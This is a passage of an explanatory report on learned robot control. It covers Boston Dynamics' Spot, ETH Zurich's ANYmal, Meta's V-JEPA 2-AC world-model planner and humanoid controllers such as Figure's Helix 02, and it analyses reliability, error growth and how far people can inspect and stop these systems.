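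Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, uses a neural network to adjust the inputs of a hand-written controller that still computes the forces. Researchers at ETH Zurich use a network to command the joints of a similar robot, ANYmal, directly. Both teams train their networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

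### How Spot chose its steps before learning

Spot's older software relied on model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the robot to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and plans again from the new state. It searches for the actions u_0, u_1, … that minimise a total cost Σ c(x_k, u_k), subject to the model x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and to stated limits on the states x and actions u.

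Engineers can write the physics f by hand, but rules for when each foot should leave the ground and land are harder to write. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Spot evaluated dozens of MPC plans, each with a different pattern of steps, in under a millisecond. A hand-written scoring function, much like the decision function in a 4D/RCS node, rated the plans, and Spot carried out the best one.

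*Robotic Step Timing and Sequencing Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a patent application that the tracking site Prosecution Insights lists under Boston Dynamics, gives examples of the costs in such a function. A plan scores worse if it steps into a forbidden area, stretches a leg too far or departs from the normal step timing. (A patent application describes possible versions of an invention, so the software in customers' robots may differ.)

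The older design needed a lot of computing power to run so many plans. Changing its scoring function to prevent one kind of fall could also make Spot perform worse in other situations.

### A network that sets the timing

In release 4.0 of Spot's software, Boston Dynamics added a learned policy that removed the need to run many MPC plans in parallel. In the version described in the patent application, the network receives the path planned for the body, a height map of the terrain, a map of places where the robot must not step, and the robot's state, including its joint angles. It outputs when the feet should touch the ground over the next several steps and how much to scale the walking speed. The MPC controller then computes where to place the feet and what forces to apply.

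Boston Dynamics trained the policy in more than a million simulations, randomly varying stair dimensions, ground roughness and friction. The reward favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. The company varied the conditions because no simulator matches a real floor exactly. A network trained at only one level of friction may come to depend on it, so training across a wide range gives the network a better chance of handling the real value.

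The patent application also describes first training the network to copy the older controller's choices. Reinforcement learning then improves on those choices in a simulation that runs the MPC controller. The network's timing therefore suits that particular MPC controller, and an engineer who changes the controller has to retest the two together.

### What the MPC controller still guarantees

An MPC controller can keep its commands within limits whatever timing the network proposes, but those limits come from a model that may be wrong about the floor. Suppose its model sets the maximum sideways force on a foot at 0.5 times the force pressing it down. For a foot carrying 150 newtons, the controller will then never command more than 75 newtons sideways. But if the floor is greasy and the true factor is 0.2, the foot slips at 30 newtons, which is well within the controller's limit.

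MPC also can't make up for every badly timed step. When a four-legged robot trots, two diagonally opposite feet support the body, which can tip over the line between them. In a simple model, the body is an upside-down pendulum whose distance from the balance point grows as x(t) = x_0 cosh(t√(g/h)), where x_0 is the initial distance, h the body's height and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of half a metre, an initial error of 2 centimetres grows to about 3 after 0.2 seconds, 6 after 0.4 seconds and 14 after 0.6 seconds. If the network delays the next step too long, the robot may fall even if the controller then makes the best step available.

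The retained controller doesn't guarantee balance, but it limits how the network can cause problems. The network can still mistime a step, but it cannot directly command a knee. The controller also gives engineers planned footholds and forces to inspect after a fall.

Boston Dynamics presents this restriction as a drawback, saying the hybrid "largely imposes the limitations of the modeling on the full control system". In an experiment with a different model-based controller that did not assume a regular gait, a robot using a learned policy climbed boxes more than 70 centimetres high. A safety assessor may prefer the restriction, because a controller that can only produce regular steps won't make the robot climb onto a table.

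### Spot's falls before and after learning

Boston Dynamics says the older controller averaged "hundreds of hours" between falls. It reports that Spot became less likely to fall after the change, even on very slippery or irregular ground, but gives no new figure. In a later retrospective, the company claims "everyday reliability improvements" from reinforcement learning, again without a number. The improvement is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how large it is.

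The company first tested the policy in simulations of increasing difficulty, such as lower and lower friction, and checked that it had not become worse in hundreds of situations that the old controller handled well. It then loaded the policy onto an internal fleet of Spots, which together run for more than 2,000 hours a week on various floors and stairs and in simulated weather. When a robot fell, engineers tried to recreate the fall in simulation and added it to the training or test cases. This only works for falls that the simulator can reproduce.

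A fleet of that size could produce a useful before-and-after comparison within about a month. If the robots averaged 300 hours between falls with the old controller, they would fall about 27 times in four weeks. If learning halved that rate, they would fall about 13 times, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The result would hold only for floors and weather like the fleet's.

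### Networks that command the joints

Researchers have also run Spot without the MPC controller. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, describe the first fully learned control policy on the robot. The network receives 48 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the velocity command, the angles and speeds of the 12 joints, and its own previous output. It outputs 12 numbers fifty times a second, one for each joint, and a short formula converts each of them into a motor torque:

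τ = k_p(σ_a a + q_d − q) − k_d q̇

Here a is the network's output, q the joint's angle, q_d its default angle and q̇ its speed. The formula acts like a spring with a damper, and the network moves the spring's resting point. With the published values of k_p = 60, k_d = 1.5 and σ_a = 0.2, an output of 1 moves the resting point by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If the joint is at rest at its default angle, this produces a torque of 12 newton metres.

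The scaling factor σ_a keeps torque low for ordinary outputs but doesn't cap it. An output of 8 would command 96 newton metres, about the maximum for a knee in the simulator. Miller and colleagues therefore cap the simulated torque separately, so that the network can't learn to rely on strength the robot doesn't have. Even with this cap, a robot can fall while every motor is well within its limits.

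During training they varied the ground friction, added or removed up to 2.5 kilograms, and gave the robot random shoves that changed its velocity by up to half a metre per second. To set the motors' friction and torque limits, they recorded the real robot running and adjusted the simulated values until the simulated data resembled the recordings. Randomising these values too would have been simpler, but too much variation can make a policy slower and less precise.

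Spot ran at 5.2 metres per second with the policy, more than three times its top speed with the standard controller. The higher speed makes a fall more damaging, since a robot moving three times as fast has nine times the kinetic energy.

ETH Zurich's ANYmal uses a similar arrangement for harder movements. In *ANYmal Parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) trained separate policies for walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching. Each policy receives body and joint readings, a height map of the surrounding ground, a target position, a heading and a deadline. It outputs target joint angles fifty times a second. The team trained with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, varied the obstacles, and shifted the height map by up to 7.5 centimetres so that the policies would tolerate mapping errors.

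### Why a penalty is weaker than a limit

Many of the limits in ANYmal's training are penalties, so a policy can exceed them if doing so increases its total reward. Exceeding the torque limit on one joint by 10 newton metres subtracts 2 points per time step. Standing at the target during the last second before the deadline adds up to 10 points per step. If the robot needs the extra torque for half a second to reach the target on time, it loses 2 × 25 = 50 points but can gain 10 × 50 = 500. If the other reward terms are ignored, training will favour a policy that exceeds the limit.

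The team dealt more firmly with hard landings by ending the attempt and deducting 200 points from the policy if the force on a foot exceeded 1,500 newtons. Without a rule of this kind, the simulated robot learned to jump straight down from high boxes, which could have damaged the real one. But the rule applies only during training, so once the weights are frozen, the policy may still land too hard in an unfamiliar situation.

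The real motors have a physical torque limit of 85 newton metres, and the policy often reaches it. This design has no explicit plan, so after a fall engineers have no predicted footholds or forces to compare with what happened.

### A learned layer that selects skills

Hoeller and colleagues placed a navigation policy above ANYmal's five skills. It runs five times a second and receives the final goal, the time remaining, the robot's velocity and orientation, and a compressed description of the scene from a perception network. It uses these to select a skill and give it a nearby target, a heading and a deadline. The skills stayed frozen while the navigation policy trained with them, so the policy could learn what each one can do.

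The researchers compared this policy with a hand-coded sequence of skills and targets for each course. They ran each 1,000 times per course, apparently in simulation, with obstacles near the greatest difficulty used in training.

| Course | Learned navigation succeeded | Hand-coded sequence succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in varied arrangements | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Winding raised platform with obstacles | 96.3% | 60.9% |
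| Obstacles in a straight line | 97.6% | 75.3% |

Both versions used the same learned skills, so the results support learned skill selection but don't compare learned walking with MPC. With a 96.3% success rate per course, even the better version would have only about a 69% chance of completing ten such courses in a row. The real robot crossed obstacles at up to 2 metres per second and got up after falling from a box, but the paper reports no success rate for it.

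The navigation policy also used the skills in ways nobody had planned. In narrow passages it often chose the jumping skill to turn the robot on the spot, because that skill had become good at turning in tight spaces during training. An operator who saw "jump" on a display would not expect the robot to turn in place.

The crouching skill is safe only when the navigation policy selects it correctly. The crouching policy receives a map of the terrain as seen from above, so it cannot distinguish a table from a solid box, and it always tries to go underneath. If the navigation policy chose it in front of a box, the robot would try to crawl into the box.

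Testing the parts separately is difficult for the same reason. The system contains eight neural networks, some of which depend on each other. If engineers change a skill, they may have to retrain the perception and navigation networks as well, and the old success rates no longer apply.

### How much a successful hike can show

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) reports ANYmal's best-known field result, an older one in which the robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike, with 120 metres of climbing, in 78 minutes. It did not fall and needed no help with walking, though it stopped for repairs to a loose shoe and a battery change. A review, *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), notes that the developers also reported no falls on the other rugged terrain they tested.

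The controller managed this partly by combining camera and laser data with what the robot sensed through its legs. Snow and tall grass can look like solid obstacles. Robohub's *How robots learn to hike* describes the main challenge as deciding when the visual data justify walking briskly and when to take short, careful steps. The network also keeps information from earlier moments, so the same view can lead to a different step depending on what came before.

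The hike was a severe test of ANYmal's capability, but it was too short to show that the robot is reliable enough for months of factory inspections. If falls happen at a constant average rate, 78 minutes without one only supports, with 95% confidence, a mean time between falls of at least 26 minutes. Spot's older controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls, but on very different terrain, so the comparison doesn't show that Spot walks better. *Superior Robot Mobility*, from ANYbotics, which sells ANYmal, claims that the company's learned controller is much more robust than optimisation-based ones in difficult environments, but gives no fall rate.

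### Attempts to prove something about a learned gait

*SafeMind* (2026) notes that learned walking controllers seldom have formal guarantees, and that outside their training conditions they may exceed torque limits or place the feet badly. One remedy is to filter a policy's outputs with a control barrier function, a function b(x) of the robot's state x that is positive while the robot is safe. The filter allows only actions for which db/dt ≥ −αb, where α is a positive constant, so the closer the robot gets to the boundary of the safe region, the more slowly it must approach it.

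Suppose the body should stay more than 0.3 metres above the ground, so that b is its height minus 0.3, and α is 2 per second. At a height of 0.5 metres, the filter lets the body sink at up to 0.4 metres per second, and at 0.35 metres, at up to 0.1. The filter enforces this limit rather than just penalising violations, as long as the legs can slow the descent. If a foot is slipping on ice, there may be no action that satisfies the rule. *SafeMind* points out that existing combinations of barrier functions and reinforcement learning usually neglect uncertainty, and proposes a trainable safety layer that accounts for it.

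*ContractionPPO* (2026) builds a stability condition into PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that both Miller's and Hoeller's teams used, and claims to prove a different guarantee, that nearby trajectories converge. Such results typically have the form d(t) ≤ C·e^(−λt)·d(0) + D, where d is the distance between two trajectories, C and λ are positive constants, and D allows for continuing disturbances. With C = 1, λ = 2 per second and no disturbance, a 10-centimetre difference shrinks to about 1.4 centimetres in one second.

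A proof that nearby trajectories converge would be valuable for a walking robot because it would show that a small push has a small, temporary effect. It wouldn't show that the robot is going somewhere safe, since converging trajectories can still lead off a ledge.

### Does learning make walking less predictable?

People who call a learned bottom layer less predictable usually mean that nobody has proved a bound on its behaviour, or that a person cannot foresee what it will do. This criticism is fair for ANYmal's parkour controller, which has soft limits and a jumping skill that turns corners. It applies less to Spot's hybrid, because the MPC controller still plans the steps. Boston Dynamics recommended its older MPC systems as intuitive and easy to debug, which are useful qualities but far from a proof that the robot will stay upright.

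Defenders of learning argue that a robot that falls half as often interrupts its work less, even if no engineer can explain each step. Spot probably falls less often since Boston Dynamics added learning, but the company has published a rough failure rate only for the older controller. Customers may therefore have a more reliable robot but less information about how reliable it is.

Even before walking robots used learned control, operators could only partly predict their movements. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* for release 2.0, which predates the learned policy, told people to stay at least two metres away and assume that Spot "may move unexpectedly at any time".

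The type of command also affects how much an operator can predict. Miller's policy follows a velocity command, so the operator can correct the robot continuously. ANYmal's parkour skills receive a position and a deadline and determine how the robot moves until then, so an operator who knows the destination still doesn't know the path.

A walking robot is harder to stop than a wheeled one with either kind of command. In Miller's controller, the network also processes the zero-velocity command, so a controlled halt depends on learned behaviour. Cutting power to the motors avoids the network, but the robot will collapse unless it has a separate way of supporting itself, which is dangerous on a staircase with someone below.

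## A robot arm that plans with a learned world model

Spot plans its steps using equations of motion that engineers wrote by hand. Nobody has equally good equations for a cluttered table, where the result of a movement depends on how a cup tips or a cloth folds. Meta has therefore trained a network on video to predict what will happen when a robot arm moves. The controller uses this learned world model, but a short hand-written algorithm still searches for a good action. Unlike the learned cost maps on NIST's ground robot, which only rated terrain, the model predicts the results of actions.

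*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks. The first, also called V-JEPA 2, is an encoder that turns video into large arrays of numbers. The second predicts how those numbers will change when the arm moves, and adding it to the encoder produces V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that predicts the encoded version of an image instead of its pixels.

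### Encoding the video

Meta's researchers trained the encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hides patches of each video, and a small helper network predicts the encodings of the hidden patches from the visible ones. Training reduces the difference between these predictions and the encodings computed from the full video. Because the encoder doesn't have to reproduce pixels, its encodings can omit unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

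The researchers then froze the encoder. For the robot, it converts each camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, or about 360,000 in total. This array is the encoded state z. It probably contains the position of a cup in some form, but no single number in it stands for "cup height".

### Predicting the result of a movement

The team trained the second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public dataset of people operating a Franka research arm by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts, and the team used no labels for the task or its outcome.

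An action a consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. With s for the hand's current state, the predictor P computes the encoding of the next video frame, a quarter of a second later:

ẑ_{k+1} = P(a_k, s_k, z_k)

The predictor also receives the earlier frames of the clip. Training adjusts its 300 million weights to bring ẑ_{k+1} close to z_{k+1}, the encoding of the frame that followed. A second training term compares the recording with a prediction two steps ahead, which the predictor makes by taking its own output as input.

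### Searching for an action

The operator gives the robot a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a goal state z_g. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

E(a_1, …, a_T) = ‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

where T is the number of steps it plans ahead. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two arrays. Assran and colleagues search for the minimum with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

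1. The planner draws 800 random actions from a bell curve centred on no movement.
2. The predictor computes the encoded result of each action.
3. The planner keeps the ten actions whose results lie nearest the goal state, and fits a new bell curve to them.
4. It repeats this for ten rounds and sends the centre of the last bell curve to the arm.
5. When the arm has finished moving, the camera takes a new image and the search starts again.

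In the reported experiments T was 1, so each plan was a single movement, capped at about 13 centimetres. A conventional low-level controller carried out the movement, so motor control was not learned.

The search draws random samples, so the same image can lead to slightly different movements even when the model's weights are frozen, unless engineers make it reuse the same random numbers.

### Success rates in two laboratories

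The team tested the same weights on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, running ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared the planner with Octo, a policy that had learned from more than a million robot recordings before the team trained it further on DROID.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
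| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The advantage over Octo on tasks with a cup is too large to attribute to chance, but the individual success rates are imprecise. Sixteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The arm also did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. The two tasks used different goal images, which may explain part of the difference.

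The team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia that they adapted to predict the results of the arm's actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even with a tenth as many samples, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place trial. A pick-and-place run had 18 steps, so planning took about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and would take over an hour with Cosmos.

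For pick-and-place, the researchers also did part of the planning by dividing the task into subtasks, which 4D/RCS assigns to a layer of the controller. They supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner switched to the second photograph after four steps and to the final goal photograph after ten more.

### Moving the camera

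The arm receives commands in its own coordinates (forwards, left, up), but the model has to infer those directions from a single camera image, which often doesn't show the robot's base. The team tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, then used it for all experiments.

Assran and colleagues later measured the problem by moving the camera around the table and recording 200 random movements at each position. They compared each real movement with the one the model inferred from the images before and after it. The inferred movement was off by about 1.6 centimetres on average, for movements of about 5 centimetres. Most of the error was a rotation that grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle, so the model would treat "left" as "left and a bit forwards". Engineers could measure this rotation and correct for it, but they did not in these experiments.

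People who rely on the arm can easily miss this distribution shift. If someone nudges the tripod while cleaning, the hand goes to a different place and the planner reports no error.

### Planning at two levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the human's intermediate photographs with a second learned model. The method, HWM, keeps the V-JEPA 2-AC design for short movements and adds a predictor that covers up to four seconds of motion. Another learned network compresses a sequence of ordinary actions into a "macro-action" of four numbers. The upper planner searches for a series of macro-actions that ends near the goal, and the first predicted state in that series becomes the lower planner's goal. Both levels replan at every step.

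Given only the final goal image, HWM moved a cup to its destination in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. The single-level planner failed every trial of both tasks. Its 80% success rate in the earlier experiments depended on the intermediate photographs. Reaching for the cup can temporarily take the scene further from the goal, so a planning objective that only measures closeness to the final image does not favor fetching the cup first. On drawer tasks, HWM raised the success rate from 30% to 70%.

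Each percentage for the cup and the box comes from 50 trials, five for each of ten start-and-goal arrangements. Results were highly consistent within an arrangement, so the 50 trials provide less information than trials of 50 different arrangements would. But this consistency also makes the arm more predictable, because someone who has seen it succeed with one arrangement can reasonably expect it to succeed there again.

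HWM uses the same encoding at both levels. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) train a separate encoding for each level, with higher levels predicting further ahead. In a simulated maze, a three-level version raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computation. The higher levels kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict over a long period. A second level also helped when the researchers tested plans against recordings of real arms, but they have not yet run H-JEPA on a physical robot.

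Discarding detail makes planning easier but can also remove important information. In another simulation, an object moved on its own and sometimes jumped to a random place. The higher levels retained less information about its position because they couldn't predict it. A person walking past a robot is also hard to predict. H-JEPA's lower planner scores its actions in the encoding of the level above, so anything missing from that encoding doesn't affect the score, even if the lower model represents it accurately.

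Other successors focus mainly on scale or speed. *RoboJEPA* (2026) plans on a real arm from a single final image and finds that success tends to rise with model size and fall with task complexity. H-JEPA's search refines 25 to 800 action sequences at each level over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces those rounds with a single pass that proposes several plans, and the planner picks the best one.

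### How prediction errors grow

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next one, so early errors carry forward. Suppose the model's error in a single step, starting from a true state, is at most e. Suppose also that if two starting states differ by some distance, the model's predictions from them differ by at most L times that distance. If d_k is the gap between the predicted and the true state after k steps, then

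d_{k+1} ≤ L·d_k + e

The first term is the old gap, stretched by the model, and the second is the new error. Starting from d_0 = 0, the gap is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps, the sum of this series gives

d_H ≤ e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1. With e = 1 centimetre, L = 1.2 and H = 10, the bound is (6.19 − 1)/0.2, or about 26 centimetres. After 20 steps it would be 187 centimetres, which is more than the reach of a table-top arm.

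The bound depends heavily on L. At L = 1 it is only 10 centimetres after ten steps, and at L = 0.8 it never exceeds 5 centimetres. Small errors tend to stay small while the arm moves freely through the air, but they often grow quickly when it touches objects. For example, if a finger comes down a few millimetres to one side of a cup's rim, the hand may knock the cup over instead of gripping it.

The formula gives a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. Nobody can simply insert numbers for V-JEPA 2-AC, because e and L would describe distances between encoded states, which have no fixed conversion to centimetres. The general pattern still appears in the robot data. When Assran and colleagues turned a sequence of predictions back into pictures, the cup ended up slightly lower than in the real recording. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) describes the one-step training of V-JEPA 2's predictor as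 a weakness over longer periods, and trains on whole sequences of predictions instead.

A second planning level helps by taking fewer, longer steps. In the invented example, four short steps have an error bound of 5.4 centimetres, so a single long step with an error of 5 centimetres would be slightly better. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* measured the same trade-off on recordings from real arms. The short-step model predicted better up to about one second ahead, and the long-step model predicted better from about 1.5 seconds.

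### How a search finds the model's mistakes

The planner compares thousands of actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. An action can rank first because it is good or because the model's prediction for it is too favorable. Prediction errors therefore do more harm than they would if the planner chose its actions at random.

Suppose 800 candidate actions would all leave the hand 10 centimetres from the goal. The model's estimates of this distance are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The best of the 800 estimates will typically be about 6.8 centimetres, so the planner picks an action that looks 3.2 centimetres better than it is. With 80 candidates, the gap would be about 2.4 centimetres. Searching more candidates therefore makes the chosen action look better, but the hand still ends up 10 centimetres from the goal.

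The problem gets worse when the model is less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 700 of the candidates are familiar movements that end 10 centimetres from the goal, and the model predicts that distance with a standard error of half a centimetre. The other 100 are unfamiliar movements that end 15 centimetres away, with a standard error of 4 centimetres. The shortest predicted distance will be about 8.4 centimetres among the familiar actions and about 5 centimetres among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar action, even though the familiar ones are better and make up seven-eighths of the candidates. This makes the arm hard to predict, because the search favours the movements for which people have the least evidence.

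*D-JEPA* (2026) uses simulated grasps to illustrate how a model's planned result can differ from the physical one. From the same starting position, the original model's action sequence fails, while the sequence from a version adjusted for decision-making succeeds. A few illustrated grasps can't establish how often this happens or whether the search caused the failures.

A similar loophole can arise in training, so a low prediction error is poor evidence that a model is fit for planning. On recordings in which the room changed from one clip to the next, Zhang and colleagues found that their model could predict well by encoding the background, which hardly moves, and leaving out the arm. Plans made with such a model were useless. The team fixed this by also training the model to infer the action from two successive encodings.

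### Replanning, ensembles and penalties

Frequent replanning is the best-tested remedy. A new image after each step replaces the predicted state, so the error cannot build up over ten steps. In Meta's reaching tests, the hand came within 4 centimetres of its target every time, despite the rotated directions.

Replanning tolerates such a rotation because each step can still bring the hand closer to its target. If the hand moves the full remaining distance in a direction that is off by an angle θ, the new distance is 2 sin(θ/2) times the old one. An error of 30 degrees roughly halves the distance with each step, from 10 centimetres to 5.2, then 2.7, then 1.4, while an error of 60 degrees leaves it unchanged.

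Replanning can't undo a spill or a collision, and it doesn't stop the planner from choosing an overrated action at the next step. Its benefit also depends on how soon the camera takes another image. When planning takes 16 seconds per action, someone can put a hand in the arm's way after the image is taken, and the plan won't account for it.

Engineers can use an ensemble to estimate how far to trust a prediction. They train several models, say five, from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. If the models predict that a cup will end up at heights of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 centimetres, the planner can treat the prediction as fairly reliable. If they predict 4, 7, 9, 11 and 15 centimetres, the situation is probably unlike the training data.

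The planner can add a penalty to each action's score in proportion to the models' disagreement. In the example with 800 actions, suppose the disagreement matches the true standard errors and the penalty is twice the disagreement. The best familiar action now scores 8.4 + 1 = 9.4 and the best unfamiliar one 5 + 8 = 13, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar action. With a penalty of half the disagreement, it would still choose the unfamiliar one. Engineers have to set the multiplier, and if they set it too high, the robot will avoid useful new movements.

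The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so comparing their predictions can miss errors they share. Five models trained on the same camera views could all make the same rotation error and give almost identical predictions. Ensembles also take more computation. Running five predictors one after another would increase Meta's 16 seconds to about 80. The planning objectives of V-JEPA 2-AC, HWM and H-JEPA contain no term for uncertainty, so their success rates are not evidence for or against ensembles on robot arms.

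These planners do use cruder methods to stay close to their training data. Assran and colleagues capped the size of each movement because large actions were relatively rare in the training data. HWM limits its search to the range of macro-actions that occurred in training, and *WARP-JEPA* chooses among proposals that training has kept close to recorded behaviour. Such limits add little computation and probably prevent some bad plans, but they restrict only the action, not the situation in which the arm performs it. A 5-centimetre movement to the left is familiar even when the object to the left is a lit candle that never appeared in the data.

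### Reading a plan before it runs

People who favour explicit world models argue that a person can inspect a plan before the robot carries it out. An experiment by Meta's team gives this some support. The team trained a separate decoder network to turn encoded states back into pictures, then gave the model the same arm movements once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the pictures, the cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed put when the gripper was open. An engineer can run hundreds of such tests without risking damage to real objects.

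The pictures are much weaker as a safety check on a live plan. The planner never uses them, since it compares the encoded states directly. The decoder is also learned and makes its own errors, such as blurry backgrounds. If a glass is missing from the picture, the model's encoded state may not include it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. In H-JEPA, a picture decoded from a higher level shows the robot's legs only vaguely, because that level has discarded their pose.

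A plan can be easier to read if the model uses words. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, describe a planner that represents the scene as a text list of objects and their relations. It searches through subgoals such as "pick up spoon" and scores each by a probability of success learned from successful and failed attempts. An operator can read this plan and object to a step. But an object detector and a vision-language model produce the list, so a readable plan can still be based on a wrong description of the scene.

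Designers also have a practical reason to drop the predictions, because generating them takes time. *DSWAM* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to predict future video but skips that prediction when the robot runs. On folding tasks with the same robot and data, DSWAM succeeded in 96.3% of trials, against 92.5% for a vision-language-action model (a network that takes camera images and a worded instruction and outputs motions). DSWAM was also about half a minute faster. The robot gained some of the benefit of a world model, but an operator has no predicted outcome to check.

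In V-JEPA 2-AC, the action is much easier to check than the predicted state. Each action specifies how many centimetres the hand moves and in which direction, so a few lines of ordinary code can reject any movement that would take the hand outside a marked area. This check does not depend on the encoder, the predictor or the search. It covers only the hand's position, so the arm could still crush or spill something inside the area.

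The operator's control over the goal is less precise, because a photograph can show where the cup should end up but not that the arm should keep away from the laptop on the way. Producing the photograph may also take work. For *RoboJEPA*, the researchers moved the robot through a preset motion and placed the object in its grip by hand to record the goal image. An arm is easier to stop than a walking robot, because the arm stands on a fixed base and, in Meta's version, waits for seconds between short movements. Faster planners will shorten that wait, leaving a person less time to look at the next movement and object to it.

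## Humanoids with a neural network at every layer

Meta's arm kept a hand-written search for actions and a conventional controller for its motors. Some developers of humanoids, robots built roughly like people, have instead trained every layer, from the one that interprets a request to the one that drives the joints. The US company Figure announced one such controller, Helix 02, in January 2026. Figure calls it a "single neural system" in *Introducing Helix 02*, but it contains three networks that run at different speeds, so it is still hierarchical.

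### The three networks in Helix 02

| Network | Outputs per second | Receives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Not published | The scene and a worded request | Hidden vectors for System 1 |
| System 1 | 200 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors, body and joint readings, System 2's vectors | Targets for every joint, including the fingers |
| System 0 | 1,000 | Joint readings, the motion of the robot's base, System 1's targets | Commands to the actuators |

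System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it follows the joint targets. Figure trained it in simulation, with more than 200,000 randomly varied environments running in parallel. The training data were over 1,000 hours of human movement, converted to fit the robot's joints. Figure trained the network to reproduce these movements rather than writing a separate reward for each skill, such as walking or crouching, as engineers often do. It expected the network to learn balance and posture in the process. The network has 10 million weights and, according to Figure, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

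The company gives no size for the other two networks and does not describe how it trained them.

System 0 receives no camera images. If a child runs in front of the robot, System 0 can react only once System 1 changes the joint targets or something touches the body and disturbs its motion. System 1, which sends new targets every 5 milliseconds, is therefore the fastest layer that can avoid a collision. Helix 02 uses a network both to time steps and to compute forces, whereas in Spot's hybrid controller a network proposes the timing and a hand-written controller computes the forces.

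### NVIDIA's GR00T and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics

NVIDIA's GR00T is a model that other companies can build into their humanoids. In June, the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) described N1.7 as the latest version. The model's upper part, also called System 2, is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. It divides a task, such as putting a box on the top shelf, into smaller steps. System 1 then generates the movement with a diffusion transformer, a network that starts with a rough motion and refines it repeatedly. In N1.7, one policy controls the legs, arms and hands.

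NVIDIA trained GR00T on recordings from real robots, simulations and first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The company claims that training on more than 20,000 hours of such video improves the robot's finger dexterity in a predictable way. Extra network layers for each type of robot convert its joints and proportions into an internal code that both systems share, so one model can control robots with different bodies.

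Google DeepMind uses two models that developers can also run separately. Gemini Robotics ER ("embodied reasoning") talks with the user and plans the steps, while Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action model, moves the body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented the first version to control an entire humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2. Version 2.5 followed in November. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a general language model, Gemini 4 Argon, now supervises the robot's decisions.

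Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner can call the motor model as a tool. A learned planner does not require a learned layer underneath, because a developer can give it other tools instead. In one demonstration, the planner fetched a snack by calling Spot's own functions for navigation and arm movement.

### What passes between the layers

Learned layers can exchange hidden vectors, motion targets or subtasks described in words. An engineer can inspect and change far more in some of these formats than in others.

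| What passes | Example | What a person can read | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded subtasks | Gemini Robotics ER to the motor model | The next step, in plain language | Edit, block or replace the step |
| Hidden vectors | Helix System 2 to System 1 | Very little without a trained decoder | The request above them, or the weights |
| Motion targets | Helix System 1 to System 0 | Where each joint should go next | Limits on position and speed |

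The Gemini planner outputs text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). If it sends the motor model the instruction "pick up the watering can", an engineer can find that instruction in a log, resend it a hundred times and count the failures. An operator can object to the step if the robot displays it early enough. But the instruction doesn't specify how firmly to grip the can or which way to carry it, and the motor model may not follow the instruction at all.

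A hidden vector, which Figure calls a "latent", is a list of numbers that one network computes for another. It can carry more detail than a sentence. Six words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most 6 × log₂(50,000), or about 94 bits of information. A hypothetical vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits. (Figure hasn't published the real size.) The extra capacity might encode which bowl to take and how it is tilted.

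An engineer can record the vector but can't read it directly, as with the encoded states in Meta's arm, and changing one number by hand would have an unknown effect. Retraining System 2 can also change how its vectors affect System 1, so engineers need to retest the two networks together. The operator influences the robot mainly through the request given to System 2. GR00T probably also uses hidden vectors, because its two systems share an internal code, though Exame calls what passes between them a plan.

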